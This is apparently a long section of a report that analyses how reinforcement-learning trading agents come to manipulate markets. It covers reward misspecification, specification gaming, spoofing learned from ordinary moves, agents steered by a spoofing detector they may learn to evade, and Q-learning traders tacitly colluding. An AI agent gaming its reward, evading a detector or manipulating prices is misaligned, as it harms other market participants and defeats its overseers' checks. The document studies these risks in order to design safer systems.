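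### When an omission becomes harmful

The comparison with contracts explains why rewards leave things out, but not how much harm follows. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies that harm in a simple mathematical model. In this model, a person cares about several goods that compete for limited resources, and always prefers more of each. The agent's reward depends on only some of the goods, and the agent keeps increasing that reward towards its maximum.

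Suppose the firm values two goods, savings on the price (s) and the goodwill of other traders (g), at s + g in total. Its resources allow any combination in which s² + g² is at most 100, a two-good version of a limit that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use. The reward counts only savings.

| Savings (the reward) | Goodwill (left out) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
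| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The agent starts at the top row and works down. At first the firm benefits, so an early review would find nothing wrong. After the second row, each further gain in savings is worth less than the goodwill lost. The agent stops only when no goodwill is left. The paper's first theorem generalises this to every omitted good, which ends up at its lowest possible level if the agent settles anywhere.

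The loss in this example is modest because goodwill cannot fall below zero. The second theorem covers goods that can fall much further. Suppose both goods start at zero, and each step lowers goodwill by 1 while raising savings by 1, then ½, then ¼, and so on. After ten steps, savings are almost 2, goodwill is −10 and the true value is about −8. After a hundred steps, the true value is about −98, though the reward has risen at every step. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that with any fixed reward that omits at least one good, the true value eventually falls below any given level, as long as an omitted good can fall far enough. This holds exactly when any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad.

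The theorem is a poor guide to how much damage a particular trading agent will do. It assumes that the agent keeps optimising without limit, whereas an execution agent has a fixed number of shares, a deadline and often a short list of moves. It also guarantees a loss only in the long run. An agent that learns to disturb the price less saves its client money and does less harm to the market. The good omitted from the reward may therefore improve alongside it for a long time, and the firm may never reach the point where the two conflict. The theorem is more worrying for agents with large positions, many possible moves and no natural stopping point.

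Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The designer can require the agent to leave the omitted goods as they were, which is difficult when nobody has listed them. Or people can keep updating the reward so that it covers whatever matters most at the moment. In the first example, that would mean stopping at the second row and adding goodwill to the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating improves the outcome if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world no faster than people can react. The second condition is hard to meet for an agent that makes thousands of trades between reviews.

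*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) later reached a similar result for much more capable systems. It shows that, under certain conditions, a fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. In its model, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. The paper also notes that most known cases of agents exploiting a faulty reward have been harmless, and that designers can typically fix the objective. Today's trading agents are among the simpler cases, and restricting them to a small set of actions is one way to keep them simple.

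### Profit and market stability

A trading firm would normally leave market stability out of the reward it gives an agent, since the firm bears only part of the cost of a crash. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, considered what neural-network agents might do with such a reward. Hall imagined two of these agents. "Val" estimates what an asset is worth and trades when the price differs from that estimate. "Flo" predicts what other traders will do and trades ahead of them.

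Val might misread a small change in prices, or firms might all end up with very similar models and sell at the same time, but these weaknesses have little to do with Val's objective. Flo's weakness comes directly from its objective, because if it earns most when markets are unstable, it may learn to make a shock worse. People might not notice this beforehand, since the incentive might affect Flo's behaviour only once a shock arrived.

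Hall acknowledged that human traders have this incentive too, and that rules against market abuse exist to restrain them. He suggested training agents like Flo on the rule book of a regulator or exchange, and testing whether they value compliance itself or only avoid getting caught. He also called for strict limits on risk and losses, and for stress tests that search for hidden incentives to amplify a shock.

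Hall described the analysis as an extended thought experiment and said that the risks came from possible future agents "rather than anything I am seeing in the market today". Hall thought trading firms were being cautious because they had many of the same worries. The speech is therefore good evidence that a profit-only reward can create a bad incentive, but no evidence that any agent has acted on it. The strength of the incentive also depends on the agent. One that has to sell a fixed number of shares has little to gain from turmoil, while one that can build a large position and keep all the profit could gain a lot. Asymmetric damping would weaken the incentive because it reduces the reward for gains on a position.

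The AFM discussed the same problem in 2026 under the name "specification gaming", where an agent exploits a gap in how its designer defined success. It worries mainly about self-learning algorithms that optimise too narrowly for speed, cost or profit. Such an algorithm could learn to manipulate the market, for example by spoofing, without anyone intending it. The AFM warns that adding integrity rules to the objective may not remove the harmful behaviour, and that later training can weaken those rules. It wants firms to be able to show that these safeguards still work after deployment and retraining.

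The AFM based this on academic research and did not describe a case from a live market. Its example is an experiment with a boat-racing game, in which the agent ignored the finish line and went round in circles collecting bonus points. The AFM attributes the experiment to Google DeepMind and says the training was meant to make the agent finish as fast as possible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, citing a 2016 account by Amodei and Clark, attribute it to OpenAI and explain that the reward was the points scored in the game. An agent rewarded for finishing quickly would have had no reason to go round in circles, but the designers rewarded this one for points even though they wanted it to finish.

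### Penalties, constraints and several objectives

A designer who knows that profit is not enough can add a penalty, impose a constraint or keep several objectives separate. All three work only for things that somebody has thought of and can measure.

A penalty counts something undesirable against the agent, as λ does in the selling model. It is easy to add, but it only discourages the behaviour. If the penalty is too high, the agent may hardly trade at all. Spooner and colleagues' final agent, which combined asymmetric damping with a richer description of the market, held an average position of one share in one Milan-listed stock, although its orders were for 1,000. Its daily profit on that stock equalled the average spread on about 1,500 shares, so it had probably almost stopped trading.

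The designer could reward the agent for trading more, but a market maker with a bonus of one cent per trade, for instance, could then raise its reward by making trades that each lose half a cent. In an example analysed in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), even a small reward for an intermediate step makes it best for the agent to stay at that step and never pursue the real goal.

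A constraint limits the agent's behaviour instead of penalising it. Cheridito and Weiss require their agent to end each session with no position, and the program sells or buys back whatever is left. When they let the agent keep up to half its maximum order size, average profit was between 4% and 11% higher. Part of that gain comes from valuing the leftover shares at the mid-price without deducting the cost of selling them. Such a limit always holds, but it applies just as strictly when breaking it would do no harm, and it gives the agent no reason to stay well below it.

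Spooner's thesis instead builds a limit on downside risk into the training, so the designer chooses an acceptable level of risk and does not have to guess the right penalty. But the limit applies to the agent's results on average over many runs, so the firm still needs a separate check to block individual orders.

The third option is to train several agents with different balances between profit and risk and let a person choose among them, much as a seller picks a point on the efficient frontier. The person can see how much profit they would give up for each reduction in risk before committing to it. However, this requires much more training. Cheridito and Weiss's agent needed about a million simulated sessions, so ten versions would need ten million, and each additional objective multiplies the number of combinations. The person must also be able to defend their choice.

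Designers who cannot put their preferences into numbers can have people compare pairs of results and train a model to predict which result people prefer. That model supplies the reward. Hall warned that with this method the reward function is unknown. Reviewers can normally read an agent's objective directly, but here they would have to investigate it like the rest of the agent's learned behaviour.

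## Choosing which actions are possible

A designer who cannot put everything that matters into the reward can instead limit what the agent can do. Byrd tested this in a simulated stock market by training agents to maximise profit with either a short or a longer list of actions. The agents with the longer list learned to spoof, although nobody had told them to and each action on the list was acceptable by itself.

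### A market in which spoofing pays

The market had 1,010 background traders. Five hundred placed orders at random around a private valuation of the stock, and another 500 traded when the price differed from their own valuation. The other ten were high-frequency traders that used the order book to predict price changes. A spoofer can profit from these ten because they react to a large buy order even if the trader who placed it doesn't intend it to be filled.

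At each decision, the experimental agent received the answers to seven yes-or-no questions:

- Does it hold stock?
- Did it buy that stock at a good price?
- Could it buy now for less than a reasonable price?
- Would selling now meet its profit target?
- Would selling now exceed its maximum permitted loss?
- Does it have unfilled orders?
- Has the market moved since it placed one?

The agent then chose one of six moves: buy at once, place a buy order slightly below the current price, sell everything, cancel all unfilled orders, replace them with a fresh buy order, or do nothing. The reward was the dollar gain or loss whenever it sold its stock, less a small charge for every message to the exchange. It could hold only a fixed quantity, so it could not raise its profit by building a bigger position.

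These moves are enough for spoofing. The agent buys stock and then places a large buy order just below the price. The order-book traders take this as a sign of demand and bid the price up. The agent sells to them and cancels its order.

Q-learning can learn to buy and then sell even though the buy order earns nothing. If the order costs 1 and leads to a state where selling has an estimated value of 500, then with a discount factor γ of 0.9, the estimated value of placing the order is −1 + 0.9 × 500 = 449.

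### Counting the policies

Seven yes-or-no answers give 2⁷, or 128, possible situations. With six moves available in each, there are up to 6¹²⁸ (about 4 × 10⁹⁹) policies that always choose the same move in the same situation. Byrd also trained a restricted agent that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing, which reduces the maximum to 3¹²⁸, or about 10⁶¹.

Both figures are upper limits, because some combinations of answers contradict each other. The restricted agent also never has an order waiting in the book, so its last two answers are always "no". That leaves at most 32 situations and 3³² (about 2 × 10¹⁵) policies.

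Even the smaller set of policies is too large for anyone to read through. A reviewer can still rule out spoofing, because it requires leaving an order in the book and none of those policies can do that.

### What the agents learned

Byrd trained each agent for ten market days and tested it for another ten, in each of ten separate runs. The table gives average daily profits in dollars. The detector is a neural network that scores recent activity from 0 (no sign of spoofing) to 1. The last column is the average result for the order-book traders, leaving out the one with the fastest connection.

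| Agent | Its own profit | Detector score | Profit per order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rule | 517 | 0.000 | −1,654 |
| Three moves | 405 | 0.000 | −1,776 |
| Six moves | 61,764 | 0.755 | −756,587 |
| Six moves, reward shaping | 19,987 | 0.072 | −86,130 |
| Six moves, action reranking | 21,871 | 0.043 | −83,964 |

The restricted agent was a modest but steady earner. It lost money on only 5% of days, and then by an average of $195.

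The unrestricted agent's profit of 61,764 comes from tests with orders of 2,500 shares. Its profit ranged from 23,644 with 750-share orders to 120,997 with 1,500-share orders. The detector score of 0.755 is an average over all order sizes. The agent also had rare but very large losses, which Byrd suspects happened when someone accidentally traded with the orders it was using as bait.

Taking away three moves stopped the restricted agent from leaving orders in the book as well as from cancelling them, so the comparison does not show which ability matters more. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a paper on governing AI in finance, accurately reports that the agent could discover spoofing as long as it could both place and cancel limit orders. Byrd did not train an agent that could place waiting orders but never cancel them, which would have been a useful addition. That agent would have had to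 honour every order, making orders placed as bait risky, but it could still have profited from patient buying.

### Steering the agent with a detector

The last two agents in the table could make all six moves, but Byrd used the detector to steer them away from spoofing. To build the detector, Byrd wrote a spoofing program by hand, ran it in the simulated market under many settings, and cut every trader's activity into blocks of twenty orders and cancellations. Byrd then trained the detector's network to tell the spoofer's blocks from everyone else's. The network's output is called Θ.

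In reward shaping, the detector reduces the reward for a profitable sale:

r′ = r(1 − Θ)

If the agent makes 1,000 and Θ is 0.1, its reward is 900. If Θ is 0.9, the reward is 100. Cheridito and Weiss's reward shaping left the best policy unchanged, but Byrd's is meant to change it. Byrd's shaping reduces gains but never turns them into losses, so a spoof that earns 10,000 with Θ at 0.9 still brings a reward of 1,000, which is better than an honest sale that earns 500.

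Action reranking applies the detector when the agent picks a move. Byrd's agents normally choose at random, with the probability of each move proportional to e^Q, so moves with higher estimated values are more likely. For reranking, the program adds each candidate move to the agent's recent history, calculates Θ for the result, and changes the probability to

P(a) = e^(Qₐ(1 − Θₐ)) / Σ e^(Q_b(1 − Θ_b))

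where the sum runs over all available moves b. Suppose the agent has only two options, a buy order with an estimated value of 3 and doing nothing with a value of 1. Without the detector, it places the order 88% of the time. If Θ is 0.9 for the order and 0 for doing nothing, the order's value shrinks to 0.3 and its probability falls to 33%.

Even a move with Θ at 1 has some probability of being chosen, because its value becomes 0 and e⁰ is 1. The formula also makes the agent more likely to choose a suspicious move if the move's estimated value is negative. For example, if Θ is 0.9, a value of −2 becomes −0.2.

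### Lawful trading or missed spoofing

Byrd concludes that the steered agents made high profits without learning to spoof. This conclusion depends on the detector, because Byrd explicitly equates spoofing with a high detector score, whereas under US law it depends on intent.

In a test on simulated blocks it had not trained on, the detector missed one of about 16,900 spoofing blocks and raised 36 false alarms among about 505,000 others. It also gave an average score of 0.842 to a second hand-written spoofer, but Byrd wrote both spoofers, and they follow much the same sequence in the same market.

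The final detector uses only whether each step was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the buying or selling side. Byrd left out price and size because they did not improve accuracy. They may matter more on a real exchange, and *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) includes the amount of fake volume among a spoofer's tactics. In Byrd's market, a version that only distinguished orders from cancellations was almost as accurate as the final one. Real market makers place and cancel orders all day, so that distinction would probably be much less reliable for telling honest traders from spoofers.

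The steered agents also had an incentive to evade the detector, because training favours any profitable sequence with a low Θ, which could be honest trading or a spoof with an unfamiliar rhythm. *The Agentic Regulator* describes another simulation in which a model learned to disguise its spoofing as market making. Byrd judged the steered agents with the same detector used to steer them, so their low scores are weak evidence that they had stopped spoofing.

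The profits give further reason for doubt. The order-book traders in the table lost nearly fifty times as much with a steered agent in the market as with the restricted agent. If the published figures are averages per trader, a reading under which total gains and losses almost cancel out, the ten order-book traders together lost about 768,000 a day to reranking. The agent earned less than 3% of that, and the thousand other traders gained the rest. So the losses show that the agent was disrupting the market, but they don't explain how it made its own profit.

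Most of that profit probably came from behaviour that the detector does not classify as spoofing. If profit were proportional to the detector score, a score of 0.043 would correspond to about 3,500 a day, but the agent earned 21,871.

That behaviour may well have been lawful. A large buy order affects the order-book traders in the same way whether or not the agent really wants to buy, and an agent could buy patiently and sell after the price rose. But the results look similar to those of the unrestricted agent with 750-share orders, which earned 23,644 while the same group of order-book traders lost an average of 118,565 each.

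Byrd's experiment is good evidence that steering suppresses a known pattern, but it leaves open whether the steered agents traded lawfully. It would help to know how often those agents cancelled buy orders soon after selling, and how much they would earn if they could not cancel, but Byrd reports neither.

### Manipulation by buying and selling

Limiting an agent to a few actions can rule out spoofing and still allow other kinds of manipulation. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, gave a program the same three options as Byrd's restricted agent: buying, selling and doing nothing. The program searched for the most profitable sequence of 800 moves using a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best sequences, combines parts of them and makes random changes.

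The simulated market contained 900 traders who based their decisions partly on the stock's underlying value and partly on recent price trends. After 15 million simulated sessions, the best list of orders began with heavy buying, which raised the price. The other traders followed the trend and raised the price further, and the program then sold to them at the higher price. When Mizuta replaced the market with a fixed price record, which the program's orders could not affect, the search found no such strategy.

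Byrd's restricted agent probably did not do this, because the order-book traders did about as well against it as against the honest rule, although the detector would not have recognised the behaviour. Byrd also capped the agent's holdings, whereas Mizuta's program could buy without limit. The cap may therefore have been as important to the restricted agent's good behaviour as the moves it was not allowed to make.

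Mizuta ran the whole search only once, and it produced a fixed list of trades for one simulated session that could not respond to a new session. The result shows that these three moves are enough for manipulation, but not how easily a trading agent would learn to manipulate.

A recent deep learning experiment comes closer to answering that. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained an agent that chose only how much to buy or sell at each of 21 steps and had to finish with no position. In their simulated market, the lasting effect of a trade on the price grows much more slowly than the trade's size. Twenty purchases of one unit push the price up twenty times as far as one does, but a single sale of twenty units pushes it down only 20^0.1, or about 1.35, times as far. A trader can therefore profit by buying gradually and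 selling all at once, as long as the amounts are small enough to keep trading costs down.

After 500 practice sessions, the agent bought for twenty steps and sold everything at the last step. In 1,000 test sessions, this strategy made a statistically significant profit at two low levels of price volatility, but not at the highest level, which Tsaknaki and colleagues had estimated from Microsoft share data.

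How much the agent discovered for itself is also doubtful. Tsaknaki and colleagues' reward formula rewarded it highly for buying at each step, whether or not the purchase later made money. When they reversed a sign in the formula, the agent sold first. The formula therefore encouraged the first half of the manipulation, and the requirement to finish with no position forced the second.

### Large orders that expire

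Removing the cancel action may not prevent spoofing either, because many exchanges accept orders that expire by themselves. *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, analyses a market maker with seven possible actions. It can place a small or a large limit order on either side of the book, buy or sell one unit immediately, or do nothing. Unfilled orders expire before its next decision.

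García Arenas measured how the balance of buy and sell orders in the order book affected trading in six Nasdaq shares in April 2023. For Cisco, a sell order at the best price had a 0.4% chance of trading within half a second when the book held more sell volume than buy volume, and a 2% chance when it held more buy volume. A market maker with stock to sell can therefore gain by placing a large buy order, letting it expire, and then offering its stock while the book still looks full of buyers.

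The thesis derives conditions under which spoofing is part of the best policy. When they hold, any learning method that finds the best policy will manipulate the order book. The conditions held for each of the six shares over some range of the market maker's aversion to holding stock. In an earlier working paper, *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas also found that two market makers trained together can learn to coordinate their spoofing.

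The objective still matters. The market maker's reward includes a penalty of α times the square of its holdings. When α is high enough, manipulation is no longer worthwhile, because the large order might trade and add to the market maker's holdings. But α has to be small compared with the spread, or the market maker will hardly trade.

The model is more realistic than Byrd's in using real order data, but it makes the strong assumption that traders respond to a fake order as they do to the balance of the order book in general. It also assumes that the effect lasts until the next decision. García Arenas measured the general response, and most large orders are presumably genuine. If traders learned to ignore large orders that vanish, the manipulation would become less profitable.

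### What each approach costs

Removing actions gives the most certainty, because the firm knows before trading begins that some sequences are impossible. In Byrd's market, the restricted agent earned about 2% as much as the steered ones, but this probably overstates how much profit a firm would have to give up. Byrd removed all waiting orders, when a narrower restriction might have been enough, and some of the steered agents' profit may have come from manipulation that a firm should not want.

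How much an agent would lose from a restriction also depends on its task. Espana and colleagues' execution agent outperformed trading in equal blocks without leaving any orders in the book, so it would lose little from a ban on waiting orders. A market maker cannot work without waiting orders, but a designer could limit their size. In García Arenas's model, at most one unit of a large order trades, so a large order directly earns no more than a small one. Without large orders, the market maker would therefore lose only its gains from manipulation. On a real exchange, some large orders are not manipulative, and the firm would lose those too.

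Restrictions on an agent's orders do not cover other ways it could influence a price. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) considers agents that use a language model to sway market sentiment, which they could do even if their orders were harmless.

Penalising a pattern keeps more of the agent's flexibility, but it works only if the designer can recognise the pattern. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) studied a much simpler case, in which a simulated trader could choose among four honest trades, ready-made spoofing versions of the same four, and doing nothing. When both kinds of trade cost the same, spoofing was among the best choices in most situations. Raising the cost of every spoofing action from the usual 1 to 4.53 made honest trading best in every situation, but making the spoofs succeed only one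 time in ten did not.

That penalty was reliable because Martínez-Miranda and colleagues had labelled the spoofing actions in advance, so the trader was penalised every time it used one. Their trader could choose spoofing from a list of actions, whereas Byrd's agent had to build it from ordinary moves that could not be penalised individually. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) similarly found, in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, that a deliberate spoofer spoofs less as the expected fine rises. In Byrd's experiment, steering cost about two-thirds of the unrestricted agent's profit at 2,500 shares, and what the agent did instead remained uncertain.

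A check outside the agent can block an order or raise an alarm whatever the agent has learned, but it can also interfere with legitimate trading. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, found that automatic order checks eliminated all conduct alerts for simulated market makers run by Claude Sonnet 5.5, but reduced the agent's two-sided trading by about 15%. All of the alerts had come from the agent trading with itself.

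Designers can combine the three approaches. They can first remove the moves the task does not need, then penalise known patterns among those that remain. Byrd recommends using several detectors to guide an agent. Keeping at least one of them out of training would be sensible, so that the agent cannot learn what that detector misses.

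## Choosing the learning method and the market it trains in

Two agents with the same reward and the same list of moves can behave differently if they learned by different methods or trained in different markets. In simulations, removing one input made colluding traders compete, and a routine way of averaging past results led investors to abandon a sound fund.

### Replaying the past or simulating a reaction

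An agent can train on recorded market data. The training program steps through the order book of a past day, the agent sends orders, and the program works out which would have traded. The records show how real traders behaved, so designers don't have to model that behaviour.

However, when an agent trains on a replay of market records, its orders cannot change those records. Suppose the book shows three lots for sale at 100 and three more at 101. A real buyer who took the three cheaper lots would have to pay 101 for the next one. In the replay, the next record may still show three lots at 100, because nobody bought them on the actual day, and the agent can buy them again. The agent can learn when prices tend to rise, but it will underestimate what large orders cost. This error matters little if its orders are tiny compared with the rest of the market.

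In a simulator that reacts, the other traders respond to the agent's orders, so the agent can learn how its own trading moves the price, but only as the designer has assumed it does. Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent learned a manipulation that was profitable only because of how the researchers assumed prices respond to trades. If real prices respond to trades differently, the manipulation would lose money.

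Replay may also keep an agent from learning some kinds of misconduct, as the fixed price record did in Mizuta's experiment. A firm that trains only on records is therefore unlikely to teach its agent to manipulate prices for profit. But the agent could still disturb a real market by accident, and replay would not reveal this. The firm could train the agent on records and then test it in a simulator that reacts to its trades.

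In many simulators only one trader learns. Byrd's order-book traders, for example, kept treating the spoofing agent's large orders as genuine. Traders in real markets adapt, and some of them are learning programs too. Goldstein (2026) argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank, that testing each algorithm in isolation is not enough, because each learns from an environment that includes other algorithms.

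### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Much of the research on interacting learners goes back to an experiment on ordinary product prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) had Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms over many rounds. Each program was designed to maximise its own firm's profit and could not communicate with the others. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price.

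This is tacit collusion, in which rivals earn more than competition would allow, without any agreement or communication between them. Calvano and colleagues found that the threat of retaliation sustained it. If one program cut its price, its rival responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The program that cut its price made a brief gain followed by a longer loss.

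High prices can also result from the way a program updates its estimates, as Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2024). Suppose two sellers have no costs, and ten customers buy from the cheaper one, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Both charge 8, so each earns 40. A seller that cut its price to 7 would earn 70. But ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the price the program charged. If bad luck early in training left a program's estimate of its earnings at 7 too low, say at 10, the estimate stays there and the program keeps charging 8.

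A program could also calculate what its other prices would have earned. It would find that charging 7 would have attracted all ten customers and brought in 70, so it would soon undercut its rival. The rival would do the same, and prices would fall step by step.

Asker and colleagues compared these two update rules in programs that gave no weight to future profits. Updating every price led to competitive prices, while updating only the price charged could lead to prices close to a monopolist's. The threat of punishment cannot explain these high prices, because future losses did not affect the programs' choices.

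### A market with learning speculators

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether the same thing could happen in financial trading. In their basic set-up, two speculators know what an asset will pay at the end of the period. A new asset then replaces it. The authors suggest thinking of options that are about to expire. Three other participants trade with the speculators:

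- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts, for reasons that have nothing to do with the asset's value.
- Information-insensitive investors, such as pension funds hedging a risk or small investors following price charts, ignore news. They buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above.
- A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, but not who sent them, and sets the price. It tries to avoid a large position of its own and to keep the price close to the asset's value.

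When two speculators have good news about an asset, both want to buy it, but each one's buying raises the price for both. In a simplified version without noise, suppose the asset is worth 12 more than usual and each unit bought raises the price by 1.

| | Units each buys | Price rise | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 and 4 | 8 | 16 and 16 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 |
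| One holds back, the other does not | 3 and 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.5 and 20.25 |

Holding back is better for the pair, but each speculator is tempted to buy more while the other restrains itself. Dou and colleagues measure collusion with an index:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 under competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. In the example, a profit of 17.5 each gives a high index of 0.75, but that profit is only about 9% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel of two earns an eighth more than competitors do.

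Dou and colleagues then replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs. Each program's state was the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value. With 31 possible prices, ten possible values and 15 order sizes, each program had to learn 31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 estimates. The learning rate was 0.01 and the discount factor 0.95. The programs were given no information about how the market worked or about each other's orders.

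Dou and colleagues ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times and continued every run until neither program had changed its policy for a million periods. This took about 20 million to 50 billion periods, depending on the experiment.

### Collusion by punishment

In a market with little noise trading and many information-insensitive investors, Dou and colleagues' index averaged about 0.75, and the speculators earned about 10% more than under competition. Each speculator made about 54 per period, the information-insensitive investors together lost about 108, and the noise traders and the market maker roughly broke even.

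The previous price made this possible because, when there is little noise, a price that has moved unusually far relative to the asset's value shows that somebody traded aggressively. The programs learned to hold back after a modest price move and to trade aggressively after a large one. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy and had described it in human cartels decades earlier.

The simplified example shows why the strategy works. A speculator that deviates from it earns 20.25 instead of 18, a gain of 2.25. If both speculators then compete for two periods, it loses 2 in each. With a discount factor of 0.95, those losses are worth 0.95 × 2 + 0.95² × 2 ≈ 3.7 today, more than the gain.

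Dou and colleagues checked for this behaviour by forcing one trained speculator to trade more for a single period. That speculator earned more in that period and its rival earned less. In the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The researchers also added unexpected noise orders of different sizes. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order brought no response on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off similarly aggressive trading, as one would expect if the programs react to a threshold.

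The most telling test removed the previous price from the state. The programs could no longer learn the punishment, and the index fell to zero. A developer might drop that input just to make the table smaller, and doing so would change how the market works without changing the reward or the actions.

Q-learning programs do not reason about their rivals, so it is surprising that they learn to punish. Dou and colleagues explain it as a by-product of the order in which the estimates change:

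1. Early in training, both programs trade mostly at random, and aggressive orders earn more on average than cautious ones.
2. As random trading fades, both trade aggressively all the time. Profits drop, and so does the estimated value of being in a market where the price has just moved a lot.
3. Trading aggressively after a modest price move leads back to that poor situation, so its estimate falls too. Eventually it drops below the estimate for cautious trading, which has hardly changed since the early phase.
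4. Both programs switch to cautious trading after modest moves. This pays well, so they continue. After a large move, aggressive trading still has the highest estimate, and it now works as a punishment.

The weight an agent gives to future rewards affects collusion, as it would in a human cartel. When Dou and colleagues raised the discount factor from 0.05 towards 0.95 in the low-noise market, the index rose. A developer who picks a high discount factor so that an agent plans ahead therefore also makes it easier for that agent to collude. The index fell as the number of speculators increased from four upwards.

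### Collusion by shared mistake

Dou and colleagues also tested a market in which the noise traders' orders were about as large as the speculators'. The speculators could then infer little about each other's trades from the price, so they could not use it to police each other. They still earned more than under competition. But when Dou and colleagues forced one speculator to trade more, it made a larger profit at the other's expense, and the other did not respond.

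These profits came from an error in learning. Suppose a large order earns 10 on average and a small one earns 9, and a program with a learning rate of 0.1 has estimated both correctly. We can ignore later rewards. If noise traders push the price the wrong way and a large order loses 95, the estimate for large orders falls to 10 + 0.1 × (−95 − 10) = −0.5. The program then switches to small orders, and only rare random tries of the large order can correct the estimate. If the large order instead earns 115 by luck, its estimate rises to 20.5. The program then keeps placing large orders, and ordinary results bring the estimate back towards 10.

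An estimate that is too low because of bad luck therefore tends to stay low, while one that is too high because of good luck gets corrected. The effect is strongest for large orders, because noise affects their results more. Both programs give up large orders too early, so the price moves less and both earn more. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the punishment strategy "artificial intelligence".

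The mistake also occurred in markets with few information-insensitive investors, whatever the level of noise. There, the market maker sets the price mainly by estimating the asset's value from the orders it receives. Speculators must trade cautiously to avoid revealing their information, so the price mostly reflects noise and can't be used to detect cheats.

The two kinds of collusion depend on different settings, so a developer could not prevent both by turning a single setting down. In the high-noise market, the index was between 0.8 and 0.9 at the highest learning rate tested and only 0.1 or 0.2 at the lowest. The discount factor and the speed at which random trading faded made little difference. In the low-noise market, the index ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and was highest when the learning rate and the amount of random trading were in balance.

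In Goldstein's ECB paper, the average collusion index was lower at intermediate levels of noise than at low or high levels, but it stayed above zero throughout. The paper nonetheless describes collusion at low and high levels "but not in the middle". Both low-noise and high-noise collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. In the high-noise market, the information-insensitive investors lost about 88 per period and the noise traders about 20.

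### Is it collusion, and could it happen?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the paper's use of the word "collusion". Brown argues that to collude is to have a secret agreement, yet the paper uses forms of the word 322 times while denying any "agreement, communication, or intent".

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition and if each could gain in the short term, at the others' expense, by abandoning the collusive behaviour. They argue that the law focuses on communication because people usually need it to collude, but that programs may not.

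Brown is right about the everyday meaning of collusion, but the objection doesn't affect the finding about profits. It is stronger against the shared mistake, where the speculators have nothing resembling an understanding and each would trade more if its estimates were accurate. Dou and colleagues concede that this case may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense, but reply that it harms the market in much the same way.

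A more serious objection concerns the length of training. In workshop slides discussing the paper, Yang (2025) asked whether anyone trains for so long, whether market conditions would stay the same and whether there would be enough data. If each period were a trading day, 20 million periods would take about 80,000 years. At one period per second of trading, they would take more than three years, and 50 billion periods would take about 8,500 years.

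Firms would therefore have to do most of the training in simulators. But Dou and colleagues' speculators learned together in one market from the start, whereas rival firms would normally train their agents separately. A punishment strategy that an agent learned against its training partner may not work against an agent trained elsewhere. An experiment that brings separately trained agents together would show how much this matters. The shared mistake seems more likely to survive separate training, because it requires only that each firm's learning method abandons moves with volatile results too quickly.

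Dou and colleagues describe their study as a qualitative proof of concept. They deliberately used a basic form of Q-learning, and found that giving the programs a longer memory strengthened punishment-based collusion. Goldstein argues that laboratory results for AI agents should carry over to real markets because the agents do not distinguish between the two. This addresses the worry that subjects behave differently when they are being studied, but not Yang's worry that real markets change faster than the programs can learn.

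Another objection is that the shared mistake comes from incomplete learning and that better methods would fix it. Updating the estimates for all possible orders at once, as in Asker and colleagues' experiment, might do so. Dou and colleagues answer that a program can do this only with an accurate model of how the market would have reacted to orders it never sent, and such models are often wrong.

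They also argue that firms may prefer crude methods, because the extra profits would disappear if everyone improved. This argument is doubtful given their own figures for the high-noise market. A lower learning rate makes learning slower but more accurate.

| Learning rates of the two speculators | Index of the first | Index of the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 and 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
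| 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A speculator earns more by using the lower learning rate, whatever its rival does. Both would be better off if neither used it, but this kind of individual incentive is the usual reason cartels break down. When Dou and colleagues let programs choose their own learning rates, the programs could settle on high ones. Human developers who can work out the table above might well choose the lower rate.

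More capable methods could create new problems. Goldstein describes a follow-up study with Dou and Ji in which programs that could plan ahead traded alongside traders who followed price trends. When the asset's value rose, the programs together pushed the price even higher, then sold as it fell, at the trend-followers' expense. The basic Q-learning programs did not do this. Mizuta's program had found a similar strategy alone, but these programs coordinated on it without communicating.

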